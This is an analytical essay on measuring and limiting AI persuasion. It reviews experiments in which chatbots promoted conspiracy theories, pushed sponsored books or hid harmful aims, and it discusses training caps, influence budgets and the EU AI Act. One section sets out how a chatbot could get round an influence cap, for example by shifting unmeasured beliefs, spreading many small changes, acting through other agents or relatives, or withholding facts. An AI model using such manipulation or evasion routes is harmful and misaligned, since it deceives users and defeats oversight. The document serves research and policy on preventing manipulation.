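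Detection could also help people during a conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an experiment in which 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim. Some used an interface that labelled and explained the chatbot's tactics and revealed its aim. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than those of people without the interface. The labels may not explain the whole difference, because learning that an adviser has a harmful aim is itself a strong reason to distrust it. The experiment also doesn't show how often false alarms would put people off honest advice, because every participant talked with a manipulative chatbot.

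## Comparing belief change with a standard of good reasoning

Evaluators can count the tactics in a chatbot's messages and survey people to measure how far the messages changed their beliefs. They could also compare that change with the change good reasoning would have produced. Under this approach, influence is suspect when the two differ.

Some definitions of manipulation refer to bypassing a person's rational deliberation, but *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) notes that it isn't clear what counts as bypassing it. An evaluator who compares people's beliefs before and after a conversation doesn't have to settle that question, as long as she knows where good reasoning would have led them. She could take her standard from probability theory, the facts, organised public deliberation, or what people themselves think once they know how the AI tried to influence them.

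### Bayesian updating

Bayes's rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. The belief before the evidence is the prior, and the belief afterwards is the posterior. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

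posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the pension saver thinks the new fund has a 40% chance of doing better than his old one. The chatbot tells him, truthfully, that the new fund did better in three of the last five years. If a better fund would have this record 60% of the time, and a worse one 40% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. His prior odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying them by 1.5 gives odds of 1, which is a probability of 50%.

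If the saver ends up at 60%, he has moved 20 points, but the evidence justifies only 10. The other 10 points are an excess shift, which something other than the evidence must explain. Moving to 60% would have been justified by a ratio of 2.25, which is 1.5 × 1.5, so he reacted as if he had received the same evidence twice.

An excess shift, meaning the change in belief beyond what the evidence justifies, is more informative than a raw one. Evidence that justifies a 10-point shift for someone who starts at 40% justifies only about 2 points for someone who starts at 5%. A cap of 5 points would stop the first person from reasoning correctly and allow the second to overreact.

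The calculation works well when everyone can count the evidence. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) applies it to people who see whether an AI got a task right and update their beliefs about it after each result. The justified step is

(f − m)/(n + t)

Here f is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, m is the justified belief before the result, t is the number of results so far, and n is the number of results that would carry as much weight as the person's initial belief. If someone starts at 60% and her belief carries as much weight as nine results, one correct answer justifies a step of 0.4/10, to 64%. If she goes to 68%, she has moved twice as far as she should. The researchers estimate n from how far people expect a single right or wrong answer to move them, so the standard partly compares each person's belief changes with the changes she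 expected.

Most evidence in a conversation isn't like this. Someone who thinks past returns say little about future ones might expect the three-out-of-five record from 52% of better funds and 48% of worse ones. The ratio is then about 1.08, which justifies a 2-point change and leaves 18 points unexplained. Someone who trusts past returns might say 70% and 30%, which would justify almost exactly the saver's 20-point change. All three people accept that the record is accurate.

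The ratio also depends on who chose the evidence. A chatbot instructed to sell the new fund could have cited its returns over one, five or ten years, an award, or the manager's reputation. It could find something favourable to say about almost any fund, so the fact that it found something is barely evidence. A saver who knows about the instructions should therefore change his belief less than one who thinks the chatbot is a neutral adviser. If the provider hides the instructions, the saver may reason well from what he knows and still be misled. Any excess shift in his belief would then come from the information withheld from him, which his own calculation can't reveal.

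No agreed ratio exists for values. Evidence can show how much a fund invests in coal, but nobody can say that an observation is 1.5 times as likely if investing in coal is wrong as if it is acceptable. Most of the persuasion experiments measure support for a policy, which mixes factual beliefs with values, so only part of any shift in support can be excessive in this sense.

### A rational judge can still be steered

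Even if everybody agreed on the ratio, a persuader could get what he wants from someone who reasons perfectly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge thinks a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty, and she convicts if her belief reaches 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He can choose which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but he must report the full result truthfully, and the judge knows all of this.

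Without an investigation, she acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 defendants out of 100. The prosecutor does better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and also a share q of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty people and 70q innocent people, so after an incriminating result the judge's belief in guilt is

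30/(30 + 70q)

The judge's belief that an incriminated defendant is guilty is at least 50% as long as 70q is no more than 30. The prosecutor therefore sets q to 3/7, and the investigation incriminates 60 people, half of them innocent. The judge's belief is then exactly 50%, and she convicts all 60 because in the model she convicts when convicting and acquitting are equally good. For the other 40, her belief in guilt falls to zero.

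Her average belief is still 30%, since 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. Bayes's rule guarantees this, because a rational person who expected the evidence to raise her belief on average would already have raised it. The prosecutor therefore can't get more than 60 convictions, because each one requires a belief of at least 50% and the average has to stay at 30%.

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 | Average belief afterwards | Average size of the change |
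|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 | 30% | 0 points |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 70 | 30% | 24 points |
| Fully revealing | 30 | 100 | 30% | 42 points |

The average belief change from the prosecutor's investigation is zero, so a cap on it would not catch the investigation. The excess shift is also zero, because the judge reasons correctly from every result. A cap on gross change, which ignores direction, would do even worse, since a limit of 30 points would permit the prosecutor's investigation and forbid the fully revealing one. Under the prosecutor's investigation, the judge is right as often as she would have been with no investigation, but 30 innocent people go to prison.

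In a vote, such steering can make every voter worse off. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) describes three voters and a proposal that needs two votes. One voter will gain 1.1 from the proposal and the other two will each lose 1, and each voter is equally likely to be the one who gains. Each would lose 0.3 on average, so all three would reject it. If they learned who would gain, the two losers would still reject it. But a politician can run a pilot test that reveals only one of the losers. The other two then each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, which is worth 0.05 on average, so both vote in favour. The proposal always passes, and each voter loses 0.3 on average even though the pilot test's result was accurate.

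Similar results hold for a persuader who affects what people remember. In the model in *Memory Manipulation* (2026), the persuader makes favourable evidence easier to recall, which makes very confident beliefs more common but leaves the average belief unchanged. The average stays the same partly because a person who recalls nothing takes that as a sign against the claim, since she would probably have remembered evidence in its favour.

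An average shift in an experiment doesn't prove that people reasoned badly. The judge's average belief stays at 30% over all the results the investigation might have produced, but most participants in a persuasion experiment hear evidence for the same side. If they all learn about a good study they hadn't known about, they should all move in its direction, which shifts the average.

The average belief can also shift when people start with beliefs that don't match the facts. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, studies persuaders and listeners who start from different beliefs. Suppose someone gives a false rumour a 50% chance of being true and then consults a source that is right 80% of the time. In four cases out of five her belief falls to 20%, and in the fifth it rises to 80%. On average it falls to 32%, even though she reasons correctly. Someone who already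 knew that the rumour was false would have expected this fall.

So even with agreed likelihood ratios, the Bayesian standard doesn't specify how much evidence a persuader has to look for and show. The prosecutor's choice of investigation breaks no rule of probability. Objecting to it assumes he had a duty to find out more, which is a moral or legal claim. Objecting to the pension provider's omission of the old fund's guaranteed income likewise assumes a duty to disclose it.

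### Truth

A simpler standard is whether people end up closer to the truth, regardless of how they reason. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI is better at moving people towards the truth than away from it. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

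The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The table shows the average change in belief on the 100-point scale.

| Version | Participants | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

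Without the accuracy instruction, the model was about as good at spreading the theories as at countering them. No group had a neutral conversation, because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change in such groups. But participants were randomly assigned to the two sides, and in the first experiment the groups ended up about 26 points further apart. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of cases.

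Participants didn't seem to notice that the AI was misleading them. In the first experiment, those who heard the case for the theory rated the arguments as stronger and more informative than those who heard the case against it, and their trust in AI rose more. User ratings would therefore be a poor way for a company to detect misleading conversations.

There were some signs that the truth had an advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social media post before and after the conversation. When the AI had argued against the theory, the proportion who said they would probably share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 had argued for the theory, it rose by less than 9 points. These were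 intentions about imaginary posts, but they suggest that people are more careful about what they repeat than about what they believe.

Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut its effect in favour of the theories by roughly two-thirds and left its effect against them much the same. The drop was partly because the model didn't try to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often argued against the theory as it listed the facts. When it did try, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect. This experiment had no separate preregistration, so the researchers treat its results as exploratory.

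Instructing the model to be accurate left some of its influence in place because true statements can mislead. A model can pick suggestive facts and leave out the context that makes them harmless. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations promoting a theory, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. Inaccurate claims didn't seem to be what persuaded people in the Levers study either. A fact-checker who examines one claim at a time will miss much of this influence.

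The fourth experiment suggests that developers can build more resistance into their models. It tested four newer models with their ordinary safeguards and permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Claude had the largest effect even though a smaller share of its claims were false (41%, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini). Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but making more false claims didn't guarantee more persuasion.

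After the experiments, everyone who had heard the case for a theory learned from the researchers that the AI had probably misled them. A second AI rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. That is encouraging, but the correction came within minutes and addressed exactly the claims each person had heard. Someone who picks up a false belief from a chatbot at home would rarely get such a correction.

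The truth standard works for these theories because nearly all of them are false and fact-checkers can confirm it. It doesn't work for values, and it isn't much help with forecasts such as which pension fund will do best over twenty years. A message can also meet the standard while containing lies. The version without safeguards was allowed to invent evidence on both sides. When it argued against the theories, 11.8% of its claims were false, yet it moved people towards the truth. A fake deadline that hurried a saver into the better fund would also meet the standard. Fact-checking can't settle whether a true belief excuses a dishonest way of producing it, because that is a value judgment.

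### Deliberation

Political questions often have no answer that a fact-checker could look up, but people can still discuss them well or badly. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and answer the survey again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly.

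*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses such polls as a standard for AI. Its 65 proposals come from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023 and cover taxes, benefits, climate, voting and chatbot design. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed the proposals and the rest talked about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone, which makes the experiment closer to everyday use than most persuasion research.

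In the conversations about the proposals, 44% of participants said the chatbot had changed their views. On a 10-point scale, individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 on the political questions and 1.30 on those about chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction, so they include the ordinary inconsistency of people who answer the same question twice.

For each proposal, the researchers compared the average shift after the AI conversations with the average shift in the deliberative poll. The two were positively correlated for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). There was no clear correlation in the travel group. The content of the discussions therefore seems to matter, and the AI seems to push opinion in roughly the same direction as deliberation.

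Even perfectly correlated shifts in opinion can still differ greatly in size. Suppose a poll shifts opinion on three proposals by 1, 2 and 3 points. A chatbot that shifts it by 2, 4 and 6 points correlates perfectly with the poll, and so does one that shifts it by 6, 7 and 8. The first chatbot has twice the poll's influence, and the second adds 5 points of support to each proposal. An evaluator would also have to compare the sizes of the shifts.

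The deliberative polls brought opinions closer together, but after the AI conversations the standard deviation of people's answers rose by 0.11 on the political questions and 0.10 on the others. The difference from the travel group wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07), so the discussions may not have caused this increase. But there was no sign that the chatbots brought Democrats and Republicans together. The gap between the parties shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and changed by only 0.03 in the AI experiment.

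Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear, which a stranger from the other party is less likely to do. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, average opinion could move much as it does in a poll, while many individuals become surer of what they already thought.

The researchers warn against training models to match the polls, because similar results don't show that people changed their minds for similar reasons. A developer who rewarded a chatbot for reproducing the polls' results might get one that flatters or frightens people into those results. It would score well on the benchmark without prompting any of the deliberation that made the polls a good standard.

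A mismatch isn't always a fault either. A chatbot might have important information that the poll's briefing materials left out, or the facts might have changed since the poll. The researchers excluded immigration and several other issues for this reason. They recommend investigating large differences case by case and being especially suspicious of any that benefit the company behind the model.

Deliberative polls rest on value judgments, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials. The method also comes from a Western liberal tradition in which a good opinion is one that survives open debate among equals, and people from other traditions may have a different ideal. All the data come from the United States. The standard also hardly applies to private decisions, because there is no deliberative poll on a question such as whether a particular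 man should move his pension.

### Endorsement after disclosure

A study could also tell people how and why an AI tried to influence them, then let them reconsider. If someone keeps her new belief, it is harder to say that the AI bypassed her judgment. This test follows naturally from accounts that treat manipulation as hidden influence, such as the one in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023).

The closest thing to this test is a study of online shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". Among people using an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them.

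Participants could then keep their book or swap it for $1, and about a third kept it. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants decide again. In the groups where the chatbot had promoted books, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points in the search group, so most of those who had first kept their book still did.

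This is only weak evidence that people endorsed the influence, because the alternative was a dollar, not a different book. Keeping the book showed only that someone thought it was worth more than $1, and they might still have preferred another one. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so the chatbot's praise had nothing to do with their quality. On an account like Klenk's, which is based on indifference to reasons, this is clearly manipulation, whatever the readers thought of it afterwards.

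Another way to test endorsement is to tell people about the persuasion in advance. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with the same persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among the third who got no disclosure, and by 13.1 points among the third who saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. The rest saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would argue for, how it would do so and that it was supposed to hide its aim. Their support rose by 6.3 points.

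The AI label probably failed because it added no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked with an AI, and nearly 30% of those without a label remembered seeing one. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a similar result for written messages. Policy messages moved readers by 9.74 percentage points on average, and whether the label named an AI or a human as the author made no significant difference.

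In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, revealing the chatbot's purpose gave people information to reason with. They produced more counterarguments and found the conversation more manipulative, but they weren't noticeably angrier. The study can't show which part of the disclosure mattered, because everyone who received it saw the aim, the method and the instruction to hide it together.

The split between the 6 points that remained and the 7 that disappeared doesn't separate legitimate influence from manipulation, because the chatbot had the same instructions in all three groups. Some people may have rejected sound arguments because they disliked the campaign behind them, while others may have accepted weak arguments despite the warning. Some discount for a one-sided speaker is reasonable, but nobody can tell whether half is the right discount without the likelihood ratios, which are hard to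 agree on.

Shoppers reacted much less to disclosure than the people discussing policies did. When Salvi and colleagues warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products and labelled those products "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, not significantly fewer than the 61.2% without the warning. Perhaps people don't mind that a novel is sponsored if it looks enjoyable. Instructing the chatbot to hide the promotion lowered the share to 40.7%, but also made the promotion much harder to notice. Only 14.6% of that group reported any bias.

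A belief can also survive disclosure because people can't undo the influence. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people in which an AI suggested slanted text while participants wrote about social issues. Their attitudes moved towards the slant. Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had warned people before the task or informed them afterwards that the AI was biased, and that "nothing helped". Participants mostly hadn't noticed that their views had changed. Someone who doesn't know that her view has changed can't decide whether to endorse the change, so her keeping the new view is little evidence that she endorses it.

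In the conspiracy experiments of Costello and colleagues, by contrast, people gave up their new beliefs after a second AI rebutted the false claims one by one. With only a general warning, listeners have to work out for themselves what to discard. The result of an endorsement test therefore depends on how much the tester reveals. The pension saver might stand by his decision after learning that the provider paid for the chatbot, but reverse it after learning about the guaranteed income that the chatbot left out.

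Someone has to decide which of these facts he is entitled to know before his endorsement counts. The tester also has to decide whether to trust his reaction. If the chatbot has convinced him that everyone who criticises the new fund works for a competitor, he may keep endorsing his choice whatever anyone tells him.

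## Limits written into training objectives, laws and company frameworks

The tests described so far judge a finished model. A developer could also write a limit on influence into the training itself. During training, a model tries out replies, gets a numerical reward for each, and gradually shifts towards the replies that earn more. With an influence limit, it would look for the highest reward only among replies that leave people's beliefs close enough to some reference point:

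maximise R subject to D(b₁, b₀) ≤ ε

R is the reward for the task, such as a rating of how useful the advice was. b₁ is the person's belief after the conversation, and b₀ is the baseline belief. D is the distance between the two, and ε (epsilon) is the largest distance allowed. Suppose D is in points on the 100-point scale, the pension saver's baseline is 35 and ε is 10. The chatbot may then use any reply that leaves his belief between 25 and 45.

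The choice of D affects which influence looks large. Suppose one saver goes from 50% to 60% confident that the new fund will beat his old one, and another goes from 95% to 99.5% confident that the new fund isn't a fraud. The first saver moved more than twice as far in percentage points, but his odds rose only by half, while the second saver's rose more than tenfold (from 19 to 199). The second saver now thinks fraud is a tenth as likely as before, which may matter more if he is about to sign.

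Someone also has to choose ε and the baseline, and the baseline is the hardest choice. Choosing ε means deciding how much good advice to give up to block bad influence, and a company that sets its own ε has an obvious reason to choose a permissive value.

### Three baselines

In one example, a pupil is 90% sure that 0.25 is larger than 0.3, because 25 is larger than 3. An AI tutor explains decimals to her, and her confidence falls to 5%. The table compares her with the pension saver, who ends at 65. The figures are made up.

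| Baseline | Pupil's baseline | Distance | Saver's baseline | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs before the talk | 90 | 85 | 35 | 30 |
| Beliefs without the system | 90 | 85 | 40 | 25 |
| Beliefs after neutral information | 10 | 5 | 60 | 5 |

If the limit is 10 points, the tutor breaches the first baseline by a wide margin. To comply, it would have to stop while the pupil was still 80% sure of something false. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reject this baseline because people change without anyone manipulating them, and many changes are good, as when a news service keeps its readers informed. The baseline could even require a chatbot to influence someone. If a newspaper article moved the saver 20 points, the chatbot would have to argue him back toward his starting point.

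The second baseline removes that problem, but it makes the result depend on what else would have happened to the person. The pupil's baseline is 90 because nobody else was going to explain decimals to her. If her teacher had planned to explain them the next day, the baseline might be 10 and the tutor would comply. The same lesson would be forbidden for a child at a bad school, who needs it more, but acceptable for a child at a good school.

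It is also unclear what "without the system" means. For a social media feed, Carroll and colleagues list several possible baselines: a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's feed and no platform at all. They ask what to do if people would have become more polarised without the system. In that case, a limit that keeps users close to how they would have changed without it treats polarisation as the safe outcome.

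The third baseline allows the tutor to teach, as long as she does it about as well as the neutral material. It can also reveal a misleading omission. If a leaflet that mentions the old fund's guaranteed income for life would have left the saver at 20, a chatbot that leaves him at 65 is 45 points above the baseline. But using this baseline requires someone to decide what belongs in the leaflet.

None of the baselines distinguishes the accurate pension comparison from the fake deadline if both leave the saver at 65, though the third does detect a lie that leaves him at a different number than the facts would.

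### A penalty for changing people's tastes

Research on recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which videos or posts people see, comes closest to a working version of the formula. A recommender can get more clicks by changing what people like, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting such changes before deployment and penalizing them during training.

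First, the researchers train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose, to estimate how their preferences develop. They then use it to simulate how preferences would develop under a new recommender. Finally, they compare the result with "safe shifts", meaning changes they are fairly willing to trust. One candidate for a safe shift is no change, which they describe as very crude. The other is the way preferences would drift if the recommender picked items at random, as a stand-in for having no recommender.

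D is the difference between how much a user engages with a set of items given the preferences she actually develops and how much she would engage with the same items given the safe preferences. If a feed has led someone to love outrage videos, she now engages with them a lot. She would not if a random feed had shaped her preferences, so D is large.

In the penalised version, the training reward gave equal weight to engagement from the user as she is now, as she was at the start, and as she would have been after a random feed. This penalty is softer than a cap because the recommender can still change someone a great deal if the gain in engagement is big enough.

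The researchers tested this on simulated users. The table shows results for recommenders that planned for long-term engagement, when the researchers had full access to the users' preferences.

| Training | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| With penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

With the penalty, users mostly got items they would have liked anyway, rather than engaging heavily with items they would not have wanted originally. The penalty also reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but it might matter more to a company that sells advertising.

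A real company couldn't see its users' preferences and would have to estimate them. In the simulation, the unpenalised recommender's true D, measured against the random feed, was 8.6 (7.49 plus 1.09), while the neural network's estimate was 3.5. The estimates still ranked the two recommenders correctly, so a developer could use them to pick the better one. But under a cap of 5, the unpenalised recommender would have passed even though its true score was far over the limit.

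The researchers also designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would gain from pushing people towards certain tastes, which made it a favourable setting for the idea. They don't claim that real people's preferences develop in the same way.

### Taking away the incentive

Another approach removes a system's incentive to influence people without limiting how much influence it has. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Their method calculates the reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action. The system then gains no reward by changing that part, but is still rewarded for everything else it achieves.

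The first simulation is a small puzzle in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. Taking the long path earns 1 point and the short path 10, but someone is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. The modified agent's reward is calculated as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the modified agent takes the short path.

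In the second simulation, a recommender serves ten types of article to ten types of user, who are assumed to become more interested in whatever they see. Removing the incentive slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. They still drifted, because good recommendations strengthened existing interests regardless of the system's objective. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

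A system with no incentive to influence people can still influence them a lot. Farquhar and colleagues say their method makes a system safe only if the delicate part, such as people's beliefs, is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people hear from many sides, but they admit that stability is hard to prove.

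The method also suits some tasks much better than others. If a developer rewards a chatbot for pension transfers, but calculates the reward as if the saver's beliefs had developed without the chatbot, then neither a fake deadline nor an accurate fee comparison earns any reward, since both work by changing the saver's mind. A music service can please people without changing them, but an adviser or a tutor has to change what people believe. Carroll and colleagues make this point about software that chooses maths exercises, which has an incentive to change pupils' beliefs and would be useless if it ignored that incentive.

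### From preference penalties to an explicit budget

A limit on changes in preferences assumes that some version of the person has the right preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine this assumption with the example of a man called Bob. Bob hates conspiracy content and rates his first exposure to it at −100, but that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. Over three exposures his ratings add up to +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at the time will convert him.

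A system that sticks to Bob's initial ratings does not influence him. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he first uses the system, the same rule keeps him one. The researchers compared eight rules for deciding which preferences count. Each rule either led to influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be practical, in some cases preventing the system from doing anything.

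They also point out that the mathematics can't determine which Bob is right. If the content were exercise classes instead of conspiracy theories, the numbers could stay the same, and many people would side with the Bob who had come to like them.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) defines an explicit influence budget, which seems to be the closest anyone has come to the kind discussed here. It is a mathematical sketch in a workshop paper, with no experiment. At each time step, the constraint compares a person's expected preferences with the AI system to those with a baseline system and computes the distance between them. The sum of these distances may not exceed a budget B, and no single distance may exceed a second limit, δ.

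The baseline can vary with the setting. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline. If an AI tutor then changes its pupils exactly as a human tutor would, it uses none of its budget, which solves most of the problem with decimals. An AI tutor still uses some of its budget if it teaches much better than a human.

Because the formula adds up the distance at every step, it counts a lasting change repeatedly. With monthly steps, a 10-point shift that never fades uses 120 points of the budget in a year. If only 40% of the remaining shift survives each month, it uses about 17. Oddly, a correction that permanently frees someone from a false belief would therefore use about seven times as much of the budget as a campaign message that has the same initial effect but soon wears off.

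The second limit is supposed to restrict the speed of change, but as written it restricts how far a person is from the baseline at any moment. If δ is 5, a system that moves a person by 1 point a month would break the limit in the sixth month, although it never moved her quickly. The formula also averages a person's possible future preferences before it measures the distance, so a system equally likely to push her 20 points up or down would score zero, much as opposite shifts cancel in a net total for a population.

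Kanwal and Tran consider size but also add other rules, one of which is that errors in the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences must not be expected to grow. This rule would prohibit the fake deadline, however small its effect. It might allow the omission of the guaranteed income, because the saver didn't know about the guarantee before the conversation either.

Another rule requires that people, looking back at the end, endorse the whole course of events. Bob's case is a problem for this rule too, because once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he is glad that it happened. The paper leaves open the distance measure, the baseline and the size of the budget, and says that each choice involves value judgments as well as facts.

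### How influence could get round a cap

Nobody has published a test of such a cap on a capable chatbot talking with real people, so we can only infer its weaknesses from the incentives it creates. The simplest weakness is that the chatbot can influence beliefs that nobody measures. If the cap covers a saver's rating of the statement "I should move my savings", a chatbot could convince him that his employer is about to go bankrupt without changing that rating. A week later, he may decide on his own to move his savings.

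Measuring more beliefs helps, but the total then depends on how D combines them. Kanwal and Tran mention two common options: adding up the changes, or using Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Under a Euclidean cap of 10, a system may move one belief by 10 points or a hundred beliefs by 1 point each, because √(100 × 1²) is also 10. The hundred small changes add up to ten times as much change, and a developer who trained a model to maximize total change under the cap would probably end up with a system that spreads its influence in a similar way.

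Many agents can also influence a person together while each stays within its limit. Suppose ten AI agents all recommend the new fund, and together they move the saver from 35 to 65. Their recommendations repeat each other, so he would still have reached 64 if any one agent had stayed quiet. By that comparison, each agent moved him by 1 point, and their individual effects add up to 10 points, though together they moved him by 30. A regulator could instead compare what he believes after hearing all ten with what he would have believed after hearing none, but would then have to decide how to divide the blame among the agents.

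A chatbot could also influence the saver through his daughter, who talks to him over dinner. Her own opinion might move by only a few points, perhaps because she already liked the new fund, while his moves by 20. A cap on the chatbot's influence over its users wouldn't count the change in him, because he never used the chatbot.

Finally, a system can influence people by saying nothing. Suppose the chatbot has used up its allowance when the saver asks whether his old fund guarantees an income for life. It declines to answer, he assumes that there is no guarantee, and he signs the transfer. A limit measured from his beliefs before the conversation would allow this silence, but the silence can seriously breach a limit measured from what he would believe given neutral information. The saver in the first table would be 25 points away from that belief. The second kind of limit is therefore partly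 a duty to inform.

### What the EU prohibits

The European Union has written its main rule about means and harm, in words. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, whose prohibitions have applied since February 2025, bans certain manipulative AI systems. Leaving aside the question of who supplied or used the system, the ban on manipulative techniques applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
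2. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also applies only where there is distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it covers any technique. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

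The ban on techniques expresses much of the formula in words. The third condition sets the baseline as what the person would otherwise have decided. The words "materially", "appreciably" and "significant" correspond to ε. But the first condition has no counterpart in the formula, because it concerns how the system influenced the person. An accurate fee comparison can completely change the saver's mind without meeting that first condition.

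The fake deadline probably meets the first condition because it is deliberate deception. If it rushes the saver into a fund he wouldn't otherwise have moved to, and leaves him £42,000 poorer at retirement, it plausibly meets the other conditions too. The same lie about a £200 investment probably wouldn't cause significant harm, so the ban wouldn't apply, though consumer law might. The omitted guarantee is a harder case because a court would have to decide whether leaving it out was a deceptive technique, and the answer might depend on why the provider did so.

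In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on the practices prohibited by the AI Act. They aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final authority to interpret the law. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. They assess whether a harm is significant case by case, using factors such as its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it can be reversed. They also recognise that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without its provider intending it, a case that divides philosophers who think manipulation requires intent.

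This law is poorly suited to small shifts across many people. The general assistant that slightly favours one candidate and changes 20,000 votes out of 10 million may use no manipulative technique, and it would be hard to show that any particular voter had suffered significant harm. A prosecutor could argue that the harm was to the public as a group, but would still have to prove the other conditions.

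The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) is a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose models can sign to show how they comply with their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. It defines this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Unlike Article 5 of the Act, the Code doesn't require anyone to show that a particular person made a worse choice.

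Signatories to the code agree to define measurable levels of risk and to decide in advance which they will accept. The code doesn't set a figure for manipulation, so in terms of the formula, each company chooses its own D, baseline and ε, and has to justify them to the EU's AI Office.

### What companies have promised

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, its policy for severe risks, in September 2025. A model meets the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind treats the threshold as exploratory. It covers both the size of the influence and its consequences, but the framework does not define "substantially" as a number of points, people or signatures.

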